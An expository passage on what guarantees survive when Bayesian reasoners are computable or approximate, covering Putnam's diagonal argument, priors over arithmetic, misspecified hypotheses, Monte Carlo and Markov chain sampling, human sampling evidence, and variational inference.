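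No computer can calculate the mixture. A program belongs in it only if it always produces a forecast instead of sometimes running forever, and no algorithm can list exactly the programs that do. The mathematician Leonid Levin later gave the approach a rigorous form that also includes programs that may never finish. A computer can list all these programs and approximate the mixture's probabilities from below, but it can't in general tell how close its approximation is.

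Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define a universal logic of induction, that no algorithm could avoid this problem. For any computable forecaster, we can construct a sequence of weather in which each day's outcome is one that the forecaster, given the weather so far, considers at most 50% likely. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the forecaster. The forecaster loses at least one bit every day, while the program that generates the sequence would predict it without any loss, so the difference between their total losses grows without bound.

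Dawid's forecaster treats days as independent and gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n. The construction gives each day the weather that the forecaster considers less likely, and makes the day dry if there is a tie. The first forecast is one half, so the first day is dry. The forecast then falls to one third, so the second day is wet, which brings the forecast back to one half. The weather keeps alternating in this way, and the forecaster never learns this pattern. Context tree weighting would soon learn it, but it is also a computable forecaster, so it fails on some other computable sequence.

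We can always add the troublesome sequence to a forecaster's hypotheses, but the enlarged forecaster then has its own troublesome sequence. Sterkenburg (2018) argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the approach of Solomonoff and Levin ultimately fails for the same reason.

### What computable Bayesians can learn

Putnam's argument applies to all computable forecasters, so it doesn't show that Bayesian ones are worse than others. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot proves that if some algorithm can learn to predict every sequence in a given set, eventually making no more mistakes, then a reasoner with a computable prior can too, as long as we count her prediction as correct whenever she gives the right outcome a credence above one half.

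This may leave her hardly more confident than someone tossing a coin. Belot's main example is a set of sequences that describe themselves. In each, if n dry days come before the first wet one, the nth program in a fixed list of all programs generates the whole sequence. An algorithm can learn any of these sequences with only one mistake by predicting dry weather until it rains, counting the dry days and then running the nth program. On a sequence outside the set, however, that program may run forever without giving an answer.

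A Bayesian reasoner must have a credence whether or not the program answers. In Belot's construction, her credence in rain starts at one half. If the program answers after five steps, the credence moves by only one millionth, to 0.500001 or 0.499999, and later answers move it even less. A computer can therefore calculate the credence to any accuracy, because the longer the program runs without answering, the less its answer can matter. The reasoner eventually favours the right outcome every day, but she still loses almost one bit a day, about as much as a forecaster who always says 50%.

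Belot shows that other computable priors can't do much better. For any margin, however small, some self-describing sequence brings the reasoner's credence back within that margin of one half infinitely often. If her computable prior lets her learn all these sequences, she can't give probability 1 to the statement that a computer generates the data, even if she knows it's true. She becomes arbitrarily confident in the right predictions for every sequence in a set only if a single program can list them all, possibly along with others.

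Some computable priors favour the right outcome on all but a vanishing fraction of days for every computable sequence. This is compatible with Putnam's argument. No algorithm can always determine whether a credence extremely close to one half is above or below it, so his construction can only guarantee an outcome with a probability of at most, say, 0.51. The reasoner may then guess right, but she still loses at least 0.97 bits a day.

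Researchers have also studied which data let a computable reasoner converge on the truth. The classical theorems guarantee convergence with probability one but don't identify the data streams on which it could fail. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, report that, when the reasoner's credences are computable, the data streams that guarantee convergence are exactly the algorithmically random ones.

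Their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024), defines randomness with tests. A test gives each infinite stream a score that a computer can approximate from below, and the reasoner's expectation of the score must be finite. A stream is random, relative to her credences, if no test gives it an infinite score. For a fair coin, one such test counts the heads before the first tail. Its expected value is 1, and only an unbroken run of heads scores infinity. Stricter and looser definitions of a test give different kinds of randomness, which correspond to convergence for different classes of quantities. The paper also identifies when there is a computable rate of convergence, an algorithm that calculates how much data will bring the estimate within a given distance of the truth and keep it there.

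Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, prove a related result about forecasts of the next outcome. Suppose a computable reasoner's expected total extra loss relative to the true process is finite, as it is for any mixture that includes the process. Then, on every stream that is random relative to that process, the KL divergences between the true forecasts and the reasoner's have a finite sum, so the reasoner's forecasts approach the true ones.

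In the convergence results, randomness is relative to the reasoner's own credences. The results give precise conditions for learning, but they can't guarantee that the world meets those conditions.

The philosophical dispute is partly about how to measure the exceptions. An alternative to probability uses a game in which two players take turns extending a finite sequence. A set of streams counts as small if the second player can always steer the result out of it. For a fair coin, the streams in which the long-run frequency of heads is one half have probability one, but they are a small set in this sense because the second player can keep adding long runs of heads. Belot has accused Bayesians of arrogance for being certain of success even when they will fail on all but a small set of streams. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) finds several classes of problems in which convergence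 is typical by this measure, but shows that more complex classes contain problems in which it is not.

Computability can also rule out credences that would undermine convergence. Many convergence theorems require *countable additivity*, which extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinite lists of mutually exclusive statements. The statistician Bruno de Finetti objected that this rule forbids a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is certain to win.

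Lopez-Wild (2026) proves in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that coherent credences must be countably additive if an algorithm can compute them, at least when a countable list of basic statements generates all the rest. A fair lottery with infinitely many tickets illustrates why. Each ticket has probability 0 of winning, but some ticket is certain to win, so the credences are not countably additive. Suppose an algorithm reads a description of a set of tickets and must approximate the probability that the set contains the winner. The description begins by confirming that the set contains ticket 1, ticket 2 and so on. The algorithm has to give its first approximation after reading finitely many of these facts. The right answer is 1 if the set contains every ticket, and 0 if it contains only the tickets listed so far. The algorithm has read the same facts in both cases, so it gives the same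 approximation, which cannot be close to both answers.

Lopez-Wild concludes that we can't require bounded reasoners to have credences that no computer could calculate. He ignores limits of time and memory, so a credence counts as computable even if calculating it would take billions of years. He also notes that a computable prior doesn't always have a computable posterior. The posterior is computable when the evidence is a finite sequence of outcomes with positive probability, because it is then a ratio of two computable numbers. He adds that nobody has yet worked out computable versions of the Dutch book and accuracy theorems.

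### Priors over arithmetic

Scientific hypotheses often contain mathematics, so a prior for science would have to cover mathematical statements as well as sequences of observations. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study priors over all sentences of arithmetic. They start with Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.

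These priors are uncomputable, and no formula of arithmetic can even define them. In this framework, a sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when its probability is 1, so a formula that defined the probabilities could also be used to pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic can do this.

Suppose we require probability 1 only for sentences that can be proved from the usual axioms, but keep a natural rule for statements about all numbers. Every true statement about numbers must still have probability 1. The rule says that the probability that every number has a property is the limit of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Take the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a calculation can prove each case, so the first n cases together have probability 1 for every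 n. The rule then gives the general statement probability 1, whether or not it has a proof. Repeating the argument for more complex statements covers the remaining truths.

Without this rule, Mercier and colleagues find priors that a computer can approximate in the limit. One construction goes through all sentences in order. It accepts each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already accepted, and otherwise accepts the sentence's negation. Averaging several of the resulting collections, each started from different empirical claims, gives a prior that can learn from evidence. But the computer's estimates may rise and fall as they converge, and there is no bound at any stage on how far they are from the final value.

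A computable prior cannot give probability 1 to every provable sentence. If one did, an algorithm could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the conjunction of all the choices so far has positive probability. The chosen sentences would form a consistent list that includes all the axioms and settles every question of arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can produce such a list. A computable reasoner must therefore be uncertain about some provable sentences, which requires a different account of rational credence.

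### When the truth is outside the set

A computable reasoner can't include every computable hypothesis in her prior, so she may well have left out the truth. Her loss is still close to that of the best hypothesis she included, but this no longer means that she learns the truth or is calibrated.

Suppose the chance of rain is 50% every day, but a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, 20% and 60%, and gives them equal prior credence. Bayes' rule shifts her odds towards whichever hypothesis has the lower total log loss. If it rains on 50 of the first 100 days, the odds in favour of 60% are about 640 million to one. From then on she forecasts rain with a probability of almost exactly 60%, although it rains on only half the days. Her total loss stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's loss, but it exceeds the loss from forecasting 50% by an amount that grows by about 0.03 bits a day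 indefinitely.

She remains immune to a Dutch book and still expects to be calibrated. But she will pay $55 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains, and she loses an average of $5 a day.

Her credences may not even settle down. If her only hypotheses are that the chance of rain each day is 40% or 60%, and the true chance is 50%, both are equally wrong. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each dry day divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 days, the numbers of wet and dry days typically differ by about 100, which makes her practically certain of one hypothesis. The difference will eventually reverse, making her just as certain of the other, and she will keep switching between them forever.

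One remedy is to try to predict nearly as well as the best sequence of hypotheses, rather than the best single one. Veness and colleagues describe a prior that lets the best hypothesis change over time, with changes becoming less likely as the data accumulate. For N hypotheses, n outcomes and m changes, the reasoner's total loss exceeds that of the best sequence with m changes by at most (m + 1)(log₂ N + log₂ n) bits. With eight hypotheses, 1,024 outcomes and three changes, that is 52 bits. Although there are Nⁿ possible sequences, a simple algorithm computes the exact mixture over them with work proportional to N for each outcome. This benchmark is stronger, but meeting it still doesn't ensure that the reasoner finds the truth.

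A reasoner could also add hypotheses as people think of them. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, examines a proposal of this kind by the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn and finds that it loses a guarantee that holds when the set of hypotheses is fixed. The reasoner may fail to converge on the true hypothesis even after it has been added, because people can keep adding new ones that fit the past too closely. Suppose a coin is fair, and after 20 tosses someone proposes that the results had to be exactly what they were and that the next toss is certain to be heads. This hypothesis gives the past results a probability of 1, about a million times what the fair-coin hypothesis gives them. If the next toss is tails, someone can propose another hypothesis that fits all 21 results.

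De Heide's solution gives new hypotheses no credit for evidence that was already known. The reasoner treats a new hypothesis as if it had made the same forecasts as she did up to that point, and limits the prior weight available to new hypotheses. Her forecasts then again converge with probability one on the true ones, provided someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis. If an algorithm supplies the proposals and their prior weights, the whole procedure is a computable forecaster, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

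## Which guarantees survive when the reasoner draws samples?

A reasoner can draw samples from the posterior instead of narrowing her prior. Each sample is a complete possible state of the world, drawn with a chance equal to its posterior probability. Her credence in a statement is then the share of samples in which it is true. Statisticians call this the *Monte Carlo* method. It replaces a sum over 2ⁿ states with a count over perhaps a few hundred samples, but getting the samples can take as long as the original sum.

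### The error of a Monte Carlo estimate

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent samples, n, that is enough to keep an estimated probability within ε of the right value with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 185 samples, however many variables there are. Reducing the maximum error to 0.01 takes 18,445 samples, a hundred times as many. (The figure of 50,000 runs given earlier comes from a cruder inequality.) Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples. With 381 samples, we can be 99.9% sure of an error of at most 0.1, and with 530 we can be 95% sure that the estimates for 1,000 chosen statements are all within 0.1 of the true values.

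These are absolute errors, and even a small one can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. In the earlier medical example, someone who tests positive has a 1% chance of having the disease. A batch of 185 samples from that posterior contains no sick person about 16% of the time, and the reasoner would then estimate the chance as zero. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove a general condition for accurate relative estimates. For plain sampling of ever rarer events, the condition is that the number of samples times the event's probability must grow without limit. Accurately estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event therefore takes many millions of samples.

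### Getting samples from the posterior

Hoeffding's inequality applies here only if the reasoner can draw from the posterior, but usually she can draw easily only from the prior. In *rejection sampling*, she simulates from the prior and discards runs that contradict the evidence. The average number of simulations per kept sample is one divided by the probability of the evidence. In the medical example, 9.1% of simulated people test positive, so 185 posterior samples take about 2,040 simulations. If the evidence were instead thirty independent symptoms, each with probability one half, 185 samples would take about 200 billion simulations. Liu's simulation method can do well on average because, when there are few possible signals, most of the probability lies on signals that occur often.

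*Importance sampling* keeps every draw and weights it by the ratio of its posterior probability to its probability under the distribution that produced it. When the draws come from the prior, the weight is proportional to the probability of the evidence given the drawn state. Each simulated sick person gets a weight of 0.9 and each healthy person 0.09, and the sick people's share of the total weight estimates the posterior probability of being sick.

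Importance sampling works badly when the proposal distribution differs a lot from the posterior, because a few rare draws then carry most of the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the required number of samples is roughly 2^D, where D is the KL divergence KL(posterior ‖ proposal) in bits. Fewer samples are generally not enough, and somewhat more are sufficient, provided the logarithms of the weights usually stay close to their average.

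Suppose that 100 independent statements each have a prior credence of 50%, and the evidence raises each to 70%. The KL divergence is 11.9 bits, so the reasoner needs about 3,700 samples from her prior. The theorem gives only a rough figure here, and the true requirement could be about 50 times larger. Statisticians often choose a sample size from the variance of the estimate instead, which would give 2.8 million. With 1,000 such statements, the theorem's figure rises above 10³⁵. The number of samples that importance sampling needs is therefore independent of the number of variables only if the divergence stays small as variables are added.

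The reasoner may also be unable to tell that she has too few samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated the 100-variable case with up to a million draws. The usual check, which estimates the variance from the samples themselves, indicated a small error throughout, even where the actual error was large. Until one of the rare heavy draws appears, the sampled weights vary too little to reveal the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose measuring the share of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest draw, averaged over repeated runs. This works better in their examples, but they show that it can fail too. Suppose a million states are equally likely under the sampling distribution, and the posterior puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Ten thousand draws miss that state 99% of the time. All the sampled weights are then equal, so the check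 doesn't detect the error, and the reasoner gives a credence of zero to a state that should have one half.

### Markov chains

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* replaces independent draws with a series of small random changes. In the best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the reasoner proceeds as follows:

1. Start from any state that the evidence allows.
2. Propose a random change, such as switching one variable from true to false.
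3. For the new state and the current one, multiply the prior probability by the probability that the state gives to the evidence, and divide the new product by the old.
4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to the new state. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current state, counting it again if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.

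The method never needs P(E), the denominator in Bayes' rule, because it cancels in the ratio. (If some changes are more likely to be proposed than their reversals, the ratio needs a correction.) In the medical example, the product is 0.0009 for "sick" and 0.08991 for "healthy". If a chain always proposes a switch, it moves from "sick" to "healthy" every time, and from "healthy" to "sick" about once in a hundred tries. In the long run it moves equally often in each direction, so it must spend about 1% of its time at "sick", which is the correct posterior probability.

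The same balance holds between every pair of states. If the chain can reach every state with positive posterior probability, the share of time it spends in each converges to that state's exact posterior probability, wherever the chain starts. This guarantee holds only in the limit. The *mixing time* measures how long the chain must run to get close to the posterior. It is commonly defined as the number of steps after which, even from the worst starting point, the chain's probability of any event differs from the posterior probability by at most 0.25. Every further period of that length at least halves the bound on the remaining error.

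A posterior with two separated peaks can make the mixing time very long. Suppose hypotheses A and B each have a credence of just under one half, and the only path between them goes through a third hypothesis with a credence of one in a million. At each step, the chain proposes the neighbour on the left or the right with equal probability. From A it moves to the middle about once in a million steps, and half the time it then steps straight back to A. After 10,000 steps, a chain that started at A is 99% likely never to have left. In that case every sample would be A, so the record would look stable and the reasoner would be certain of A.

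Starting several chains in different places can reveal that there are two peaks, but not how much credence to give each. If the right credences are 90% and 10%, and half the chains start near each peak and stay there, the reasoner will report 50% for each. Proposing larger changes can help if she knows where the peaks are, but no efficient recipe for proposals works on every network. A chain that always mixed in polynomial time would give fast randomised estimates of every posterior, which the hardness results for approximate inference rule out under standard assumptions.

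### Decisions from one or a few samples

Choosing an action can take far fewer samples than estimating a probability. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many samples a reasoner should draw if each one takes time. In their basic model, one of two actions is right. An ideal reasoner chooses the more probable one, which is right with posterior probability p. A sampling reasoner draws an odd number of samples and chooses the action that is right in most of them. If the majority favours the more probable action with probability q, the sampling reasoner is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

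When p is 0.7, she is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three and 63% with five, against 70% for the ideal reasoner. The differences are smaller when p is near 0.5, where samples are of little use, or near 1, where they almost always agree. If all values of p from 0.5 to 1 are equally common, the ideal reasoner is right 75% of the time, against 66.7% with one sample, 70% with three and 71.4% with five. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

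The best number of samples depends on how long sampling takes relative to acting. Suppose that drawing a sample takes one second, acting takes five, and a right choice gains a point while a wrong one loses a point. In an hour, a reasoner who draws one sample per decision makes 600 decisions and expects to gain 200 points. With three samples per decision, she makes 450 decisions and expects to gain 180 points. If acting takes 20 seconds instead, three samples are better than one. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

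The conclusion depends on the payoffs. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. A reasoner who draws one sample will imagine an empty chamber five times in six and pull the trigger. Even if she draws three samples, all three will be empty chambers 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that she could draw high-stakes states more often than their probability warrants. This is a form of importance sampling, and it gives correct expected payoffs only if she gives those states less weight to compensate.

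The model also assumes exact, independent samples from the posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one such sample may take many steps of a Markov chain. Icard (2014), in *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, adds that they compare only different amounts of sampling, not sampling with other methods. He simulated 100,000 decision problems in which the penalty for drawing a sample varied. Among reasoners who always drew the same number of samples, those who drew two or three did best, averaging a payoff of 67.4, against 65.6 for those who drew one. A reasoner who first looked at the penalty and then chose how many samples to draw averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted the penalty for one extra sample for making that choice. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues that sampling may not be the best use of limited resources, since in some problems it takes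 more work than exact calculation.

### Anchoring as a chain stopped early

When a reasoner stops a Markov chain before it has mixed, her answer depends on where the chain started. Some psychologists think this explains *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. People then gave higher estimates when the wheel had shown a high number.

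Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested a model in which people start from the anchor and adjust it by a procedure like Metropolis–Hastings. The number of steps minimises the expected penalty for error plus the penalty for time. Suppose the anchor is 40 points too high, each step removes on average a tenth of the remaining bias, and the penalty for a step equals the penalty for one point of error. The first step removes 4 points, but once the bias falls below 10 points, another step removes less than one point, so it is best to stop after 14 steps, with about 9 points of bias left. If the penalty for error doubles, it is best to stop after 20 steps, with about 5 points left. Noah Goodman and his co-authors had earlier analysed this trade-off mathematically and found that reasonably accurate decisions are possible long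 before the chain reaches the posterior.

In two experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that people adjusted less when time was penalized and more when errors were penalized, whether the experimenters supplied the anchor or people came up with it themselves. This supports the idea that people trade accuracy against time, but it is weaker evidence that they use a Markov chain, because any gradual method of adjustment could produce the same pattern. A reasoner who stops at the best point balances her expected error against the time needed to reduce it, so her error may still be large.

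### Do people reason by sampling?

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing individuals with groups. Vul and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. The proportion of people who put a new object in a given category closely matched the Bayesian probability. But each person's answers across seven test objects looked as if they came from one or a few sorting rules, with more probable rules appearing more often. In 25 experiments on repeated guessing, Vul and colleagues also found that people behaved as if they drew more samples when more money was at stake (a correlation of 0.61).

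*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when the same person answers the same question again. When two gambles have similar expected values, people reverse their choice about a quarter of the time. In one task that required combining several clues, repeated trials showed that about two thirds of the errors in people's inferences were random rather than systematic. Successive estimates also tend to be similar, with occasional large jumps. A Markov chain that mostly takes small steps would produce this pattern, but independent sampling would not. This favours chains over the exact samples in Vul and colleagues' model, although a slow drift in attention could also make successive answers similar.

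A more direct test is to ask people which outcomes come to mind before they choose. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* reports two such experiments. Overall, people named rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough, but their first responses didn't show this bias. They seldom repeated an outcome and tended to name one of similar value next. The order of the responses fits a chain, but their frequencies don't match the correct probabilities. There was also no sign that people favoured extreme outcomes as such, which they would do if they followed Vul and colleagues' suggestion for high stakes.

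People's probability judgements often break the axioms as well. Many people give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. *The samplr package*, which describes software for comparing sampling algorithms with human data, lists this among the patterns that sampling models aim to reproduce. Other models can reproduce it too, so the fallacy alone can't show that people sample. According to *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, in one rival model people have coherent credences but read them with random errors, which are larger for complex statements. Another model uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of questions can matter.

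### Coherence, calibration and free evidence

A reasoner who answers every question from the same batch of samples gives coherent estimates. Each sample is a complete state, so "A and B" can never be true in more samples than A. If she draws a new batch for each question, her estimates are right on average but may be incoherent. Suppose the exact credences are 50% for A and 45% for "A and B". If she draws ten new samples for each question, she gives the conjunction the higher credence about a third of the time.

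This exposes her to a Dutch book. If her estimates are 40% for A and 50% for "A and B", she will pay $50 for a bet that returns $100 if both are true, and accept $40 for a second bet that requires her to pay $100 if A is true. She is then down $10 and can't win it back, because whenever she collects $100 on the first bet, she owes $100 on the second. Drawing more samples limits the guaranteed loss. If each estimate is within 10 percentage points of the exact credence, each $100 bet is mispriced by at most $10, so two such bets can't guarantee a loss of more than $20.

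Sharing one batch of samples prevents a sure loss, but any state missing from the batch gets a credence of zero. If that state turns out to be true, the reasoner's log loss is infinite. She would also insure someone against that state for free, which could lose her money but never earn her any. The bound on total log loss therefore fails for every finite sample unless she keeps her forecasts away from zero and one.

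Her raw estimates are also badly calibrated. With a single sample, she is always completely certain. With ten, if the exact credences are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, events that all the samples favour happen only 11 times in 12. If s of k samples favour an event, forecasting (s + 1)/(k + 2) corrects this and avoids infinite losses. With 185 new samples for each forecast, the remaining error typically adds about 0.004 bits of loss per forecast, or roughly 40 bits over 10,000 forecasts. This total keeps growing unless she draws more samples per forecast as she goes, whereas the exact mixture's excess loss stays below a fixed limit. The correction can also make her credences incoherent. For three mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, they sum to more than 1.

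Good's theorem on free evidence can fail as well. Suppose a reasoner decides by a majority of three samples, and the better of two actions has a 95% chance of being right. Free evidence will raise that chance to 100% or lower it to 90%, with equal probability. An ideal reasoner is right 95% of the time with or without the evidence, because the evidence never changes her choice. The sampling reasoner is right 94.3% of the time without it and 93.9% with it. At 90%, her samples favour the worse action about four times as often as at 95%, and the certainty she gains in the other case doesn't make up for this. The possible harm shrinks with larger samples. If her estimate is within 0.01 of the exact credence, acting on it lowers her chance of being right by at most 2 percentage points, so the evidence can't do more harm than that.

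All these finite bounds require independent samples from the posterior, or a chain with a known mixing time. For an arbitrary chain, only the guarantee in the limit of infinitely many samples remains. To converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, the reasoner must also reduce its sampling error. Drawing new samples after each observation can achieve this but takes increasing computation, while methods that reuse old samples, such as particle filters, may carry earlier errors forward.

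## Which guarantees survive when a simpler distribution replaces the posterior?

*Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. The reasoner chooses a family of distributions that are easy to work with, finds the member closest to the posterior, and takes her credences from it. This is often much faster than running a Markov chain, but it gives up the guarantee that sampling provides, that the error shrinks as the number of samples grows. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2021) stress in *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* that methods of this kind remain approximate however long the computer runs.

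The most common choice is the *mean-field* family, which treats all the unknowns as independent. For 100 yes-or-no variables, a distribution in this family is a list of 100 probabilities instead of a table of 2¹⁰⁰.

### The evidence lower bound

Let q be the simpler distribution, z a complete state of the world and E the evidence. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence

KL(q ‖ posterior) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / P(z | E)]

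where the sum runs over all states. The reasoner can't calculate this directly, because P(z | E) equals P(z, E)/P(E), and P(E) is the enormous sum she wants to avoid. But P(E) is the same for every state, so it comes out of the sum:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = log P(E) − Σ q(z) log [P(z, E) / q(z)]

The last sum is the *evidence lower bound*. It cannot exceed log P(E), because a KL divergence is never negative. Raising the bound by one bit lowers the KL divergence between q and the posterior by one bit, so the reasoner can look for the best q without knowing P(E).

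In the earlier medical example, a positive test has a joint probability of 0.0009 with being sick and 0.08991 with being healthy. If q gives each state a probability of 50%, the bound is −5.80 bits. If q gives 1% to sick and 99% to healthy, the bound is −3.46 bits, which is almost exactly log P(E), so no other q can do noticeably better.

In a Bayesian network, log P(z, E) is a sum with one term for each probability table. If q treats the variables as independent and each variable is binary with at most three parents, averaging each term under q involves at most 16 combinations of values, or at most 1,600 in total for 100 variables.

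The same inequality extends the log-loss guarantee for mixtures. Rearranged, it bounds an exact reasoner's log loss on the evidence by the average loss of the hypotheses, weighted by any q, plus KL(q ‖ prior). When q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the KL term is minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior, which gives the earlier bound. The guarantee holds for forecasts from the exact mixture but doesn't carry over to forecasts from q.

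### Wrong confidence

Suppose the posterior for two unknown quantities is Gaussian (bell-shaped), each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For an independent Gaussian approximation with the right means and variances v₁ and v₂, the KL divergence is, apart from a constant,

½ [(v₁ + v₂)/0.19 − ln v₁ − ln v₂]

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². This is smallest when both variances are 0.19. The means are right, but the variances are less than a fifth of what they should be. Each is the variance that one quantity would have if the reasoner already knew the other. An interval that she believes has a 95% chance of containing the first quantity really has a chance of about 61%.

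She assigns a variance of 0.38 to both the sum and the difference of the two quantities. The actual variances are 3.8 and 0.2, so she is overconfident about the sum but underconfident about the difference.

A different measure of closeness would change these errors but couldn't remove them all. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that, when the unknown quantities are correlated, an approximation that treats them as independent can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty. In the Gaussian case, these are the variance of each quantity, its variance once the others are known, and the *generalized variance*, which measures how widely the quantities spread together.

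| Distribution | Variance of each | Variance of each, given the other | Generalized variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Independent, smallest KL(q ‖ posterior) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Independent, smallest KL(posterior ‖ q) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent, right generalized variance | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The relevant divergence for a forecaster is KL(posterior ‖ q), her expected extra log loss from using q instead of the posterior. Minimising it exactly generally requires averages over the posterior, which she can't compute.

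The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose a reasoner has 55% credence in each of two independent statements, A and B. A source that is wrong one time in 500 then reports that the two statements are either both true or both false. The exact posterior gives about 60% to "both true" and 40% to "both false", so her credence in A should be 59.9%.

A standard algorithm for the mean-field family updates one variable at a time, holding the other fixed. Starting from 55% for B, it sets A to 69%, then B to 93%, then A to 99.6%, and soon settles at 99.8% for both. If B started near zero, it would settle at 0.3% for both, a worse approximation that no change to a single variable can improve. KL(q ‖ posterior) is large when q gives much probability to states that are very unlikely under the posterior, which here are the states where A and B differ. An independent q can give those states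 little probability only if its probabilities for A and B are both near 0% or both near 100%.

By this measure, the 99.8% answer is 0.74 bits from the posterior, while an independent distribution that gives each statement its correct probability of 59.9% is 3.3 bits away. The order reverses under expected log loss, where the overconfident 99.8% answer loses an extra 6.4 bits on average and the distribution with the correct probabilities loses an extra 0.95.

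### Coherence and free evidence

In *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, Bruinsma, Foong and Turner call variational inference incoherent because its answers differ from those implied by the rules of probability. The inconsistency is between the reasoner's credences before and after she sees the evidence. Once she has fitted the simpler distribution q, her new credences all come from it, so no set of bets offered then can guarantee her a loss.

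A bookmaker who can trade with her before and after the report can still exploit her. Before the report, her prior makes $59.90 a fair price for selling him a bet that pays $100 if A is true and is void unless the source reports a match. If the source does report a match, she will buy the same bet back for $99.80. The payouts cancel and she has lost $39.90. A side bet on what the source will report can spread this loss over both cases, so that she loses whatever it reports. The bookmaker has to know the exact posterior, which in a large problem would take more computation than the reasoner has.

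Good's theorem fails as well. Suppose a bet wins $1 if A is true and loses $10 if A is false. Without the free evidence, the reasoner gives A a probability of 55%, so she declines the bet and loses nothing. With the evidence, she raises that probability to 99.8% and accepts, although the bet's expected loss under the correct posterior is about $3.40.

### When symmetry protects the mean

An approximation can get some features of the posterior right even when the family is a poor choice. Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, prove that the approximation has exactly the right mean if the posterior is symmetric about a point, the family has the same symmetry, and there is a single best approximation. If the posterior's contours are also ellipses and the family allows correlations, the correlations are exactly right too.

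Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026) generalise the argument in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*. Reflecting the best approximation about a symmetric posterior's centre gives another that is just as good. If there is only one best approximation, it must be its own reflection, so its mean lies at the centre. If the prior credences in A and B had been 50% instead of 55%, the posterior would have been symmetric, but there would have been two equally good approximations, at 99.8% and 0.2%. The argument then does not apply, and either approximation would miss the correct credence of 50%.

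### What happens as data accumulate

With enough data, variational inference can still find the truth. Wang and Blei (2017) prove in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* that, under certain conditions, the approximation concentrates on the true values of a model's main unknowns. The data must come from the model, and the number of main unknowns must stay fixed, though each observation may have an unknown of its own. Three further assumptions are:

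- The prior is smooth and positive around the true values.
- With enough data, statistical tests can distinguish the true values from any others.
- Near the true values, the variational version of the likelihood increasingly resembles a Gaussian.

Treating the unknowns as independent does no harm with unlimited data, because the reasoner then knows each value exactly and no correlation remains. But convergence can be slow. When Wang and Blei simulated counts that depended on several measured factors and on differences between groups, the estimated effects of the factors were accurate by 1,000 observations, but the overall baseline was not accurate until 20,000.

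The theorem doesn't prevent the approximation from being overconfident. If the correlation between two unknowns stays at 0.9 as data accumulate, both the exact and the approximate variances shrink towards zero, but the approximate variance remains 0.19 times the exact one. The approximate 95% intervals therefore cover the truth about 61% of the time, however much data there is. *Bend to Mend* (2025) contrasts this with the exact posterior, whose intervals have the right coverage in large samples under standard conditions, and points out that correcting the variance alone isn't enough to restore the guarantee.

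*Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions* (Zhang and Gao, 2017) bounds the approximation's average error per observation by a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the exact posterior's rate of convergence. The second is the expected KL divergence of the best approximation from the posterior, divided by the number of observations. In the Gaussian example, the divergence is 1.2 bits. If it stays at that level, it contributes 0.0012 bits per observation after 1,000 observations. An approximation can therefore misstate the uncertainty permanently and still converge on the truth at the same rate as the exact posterior.

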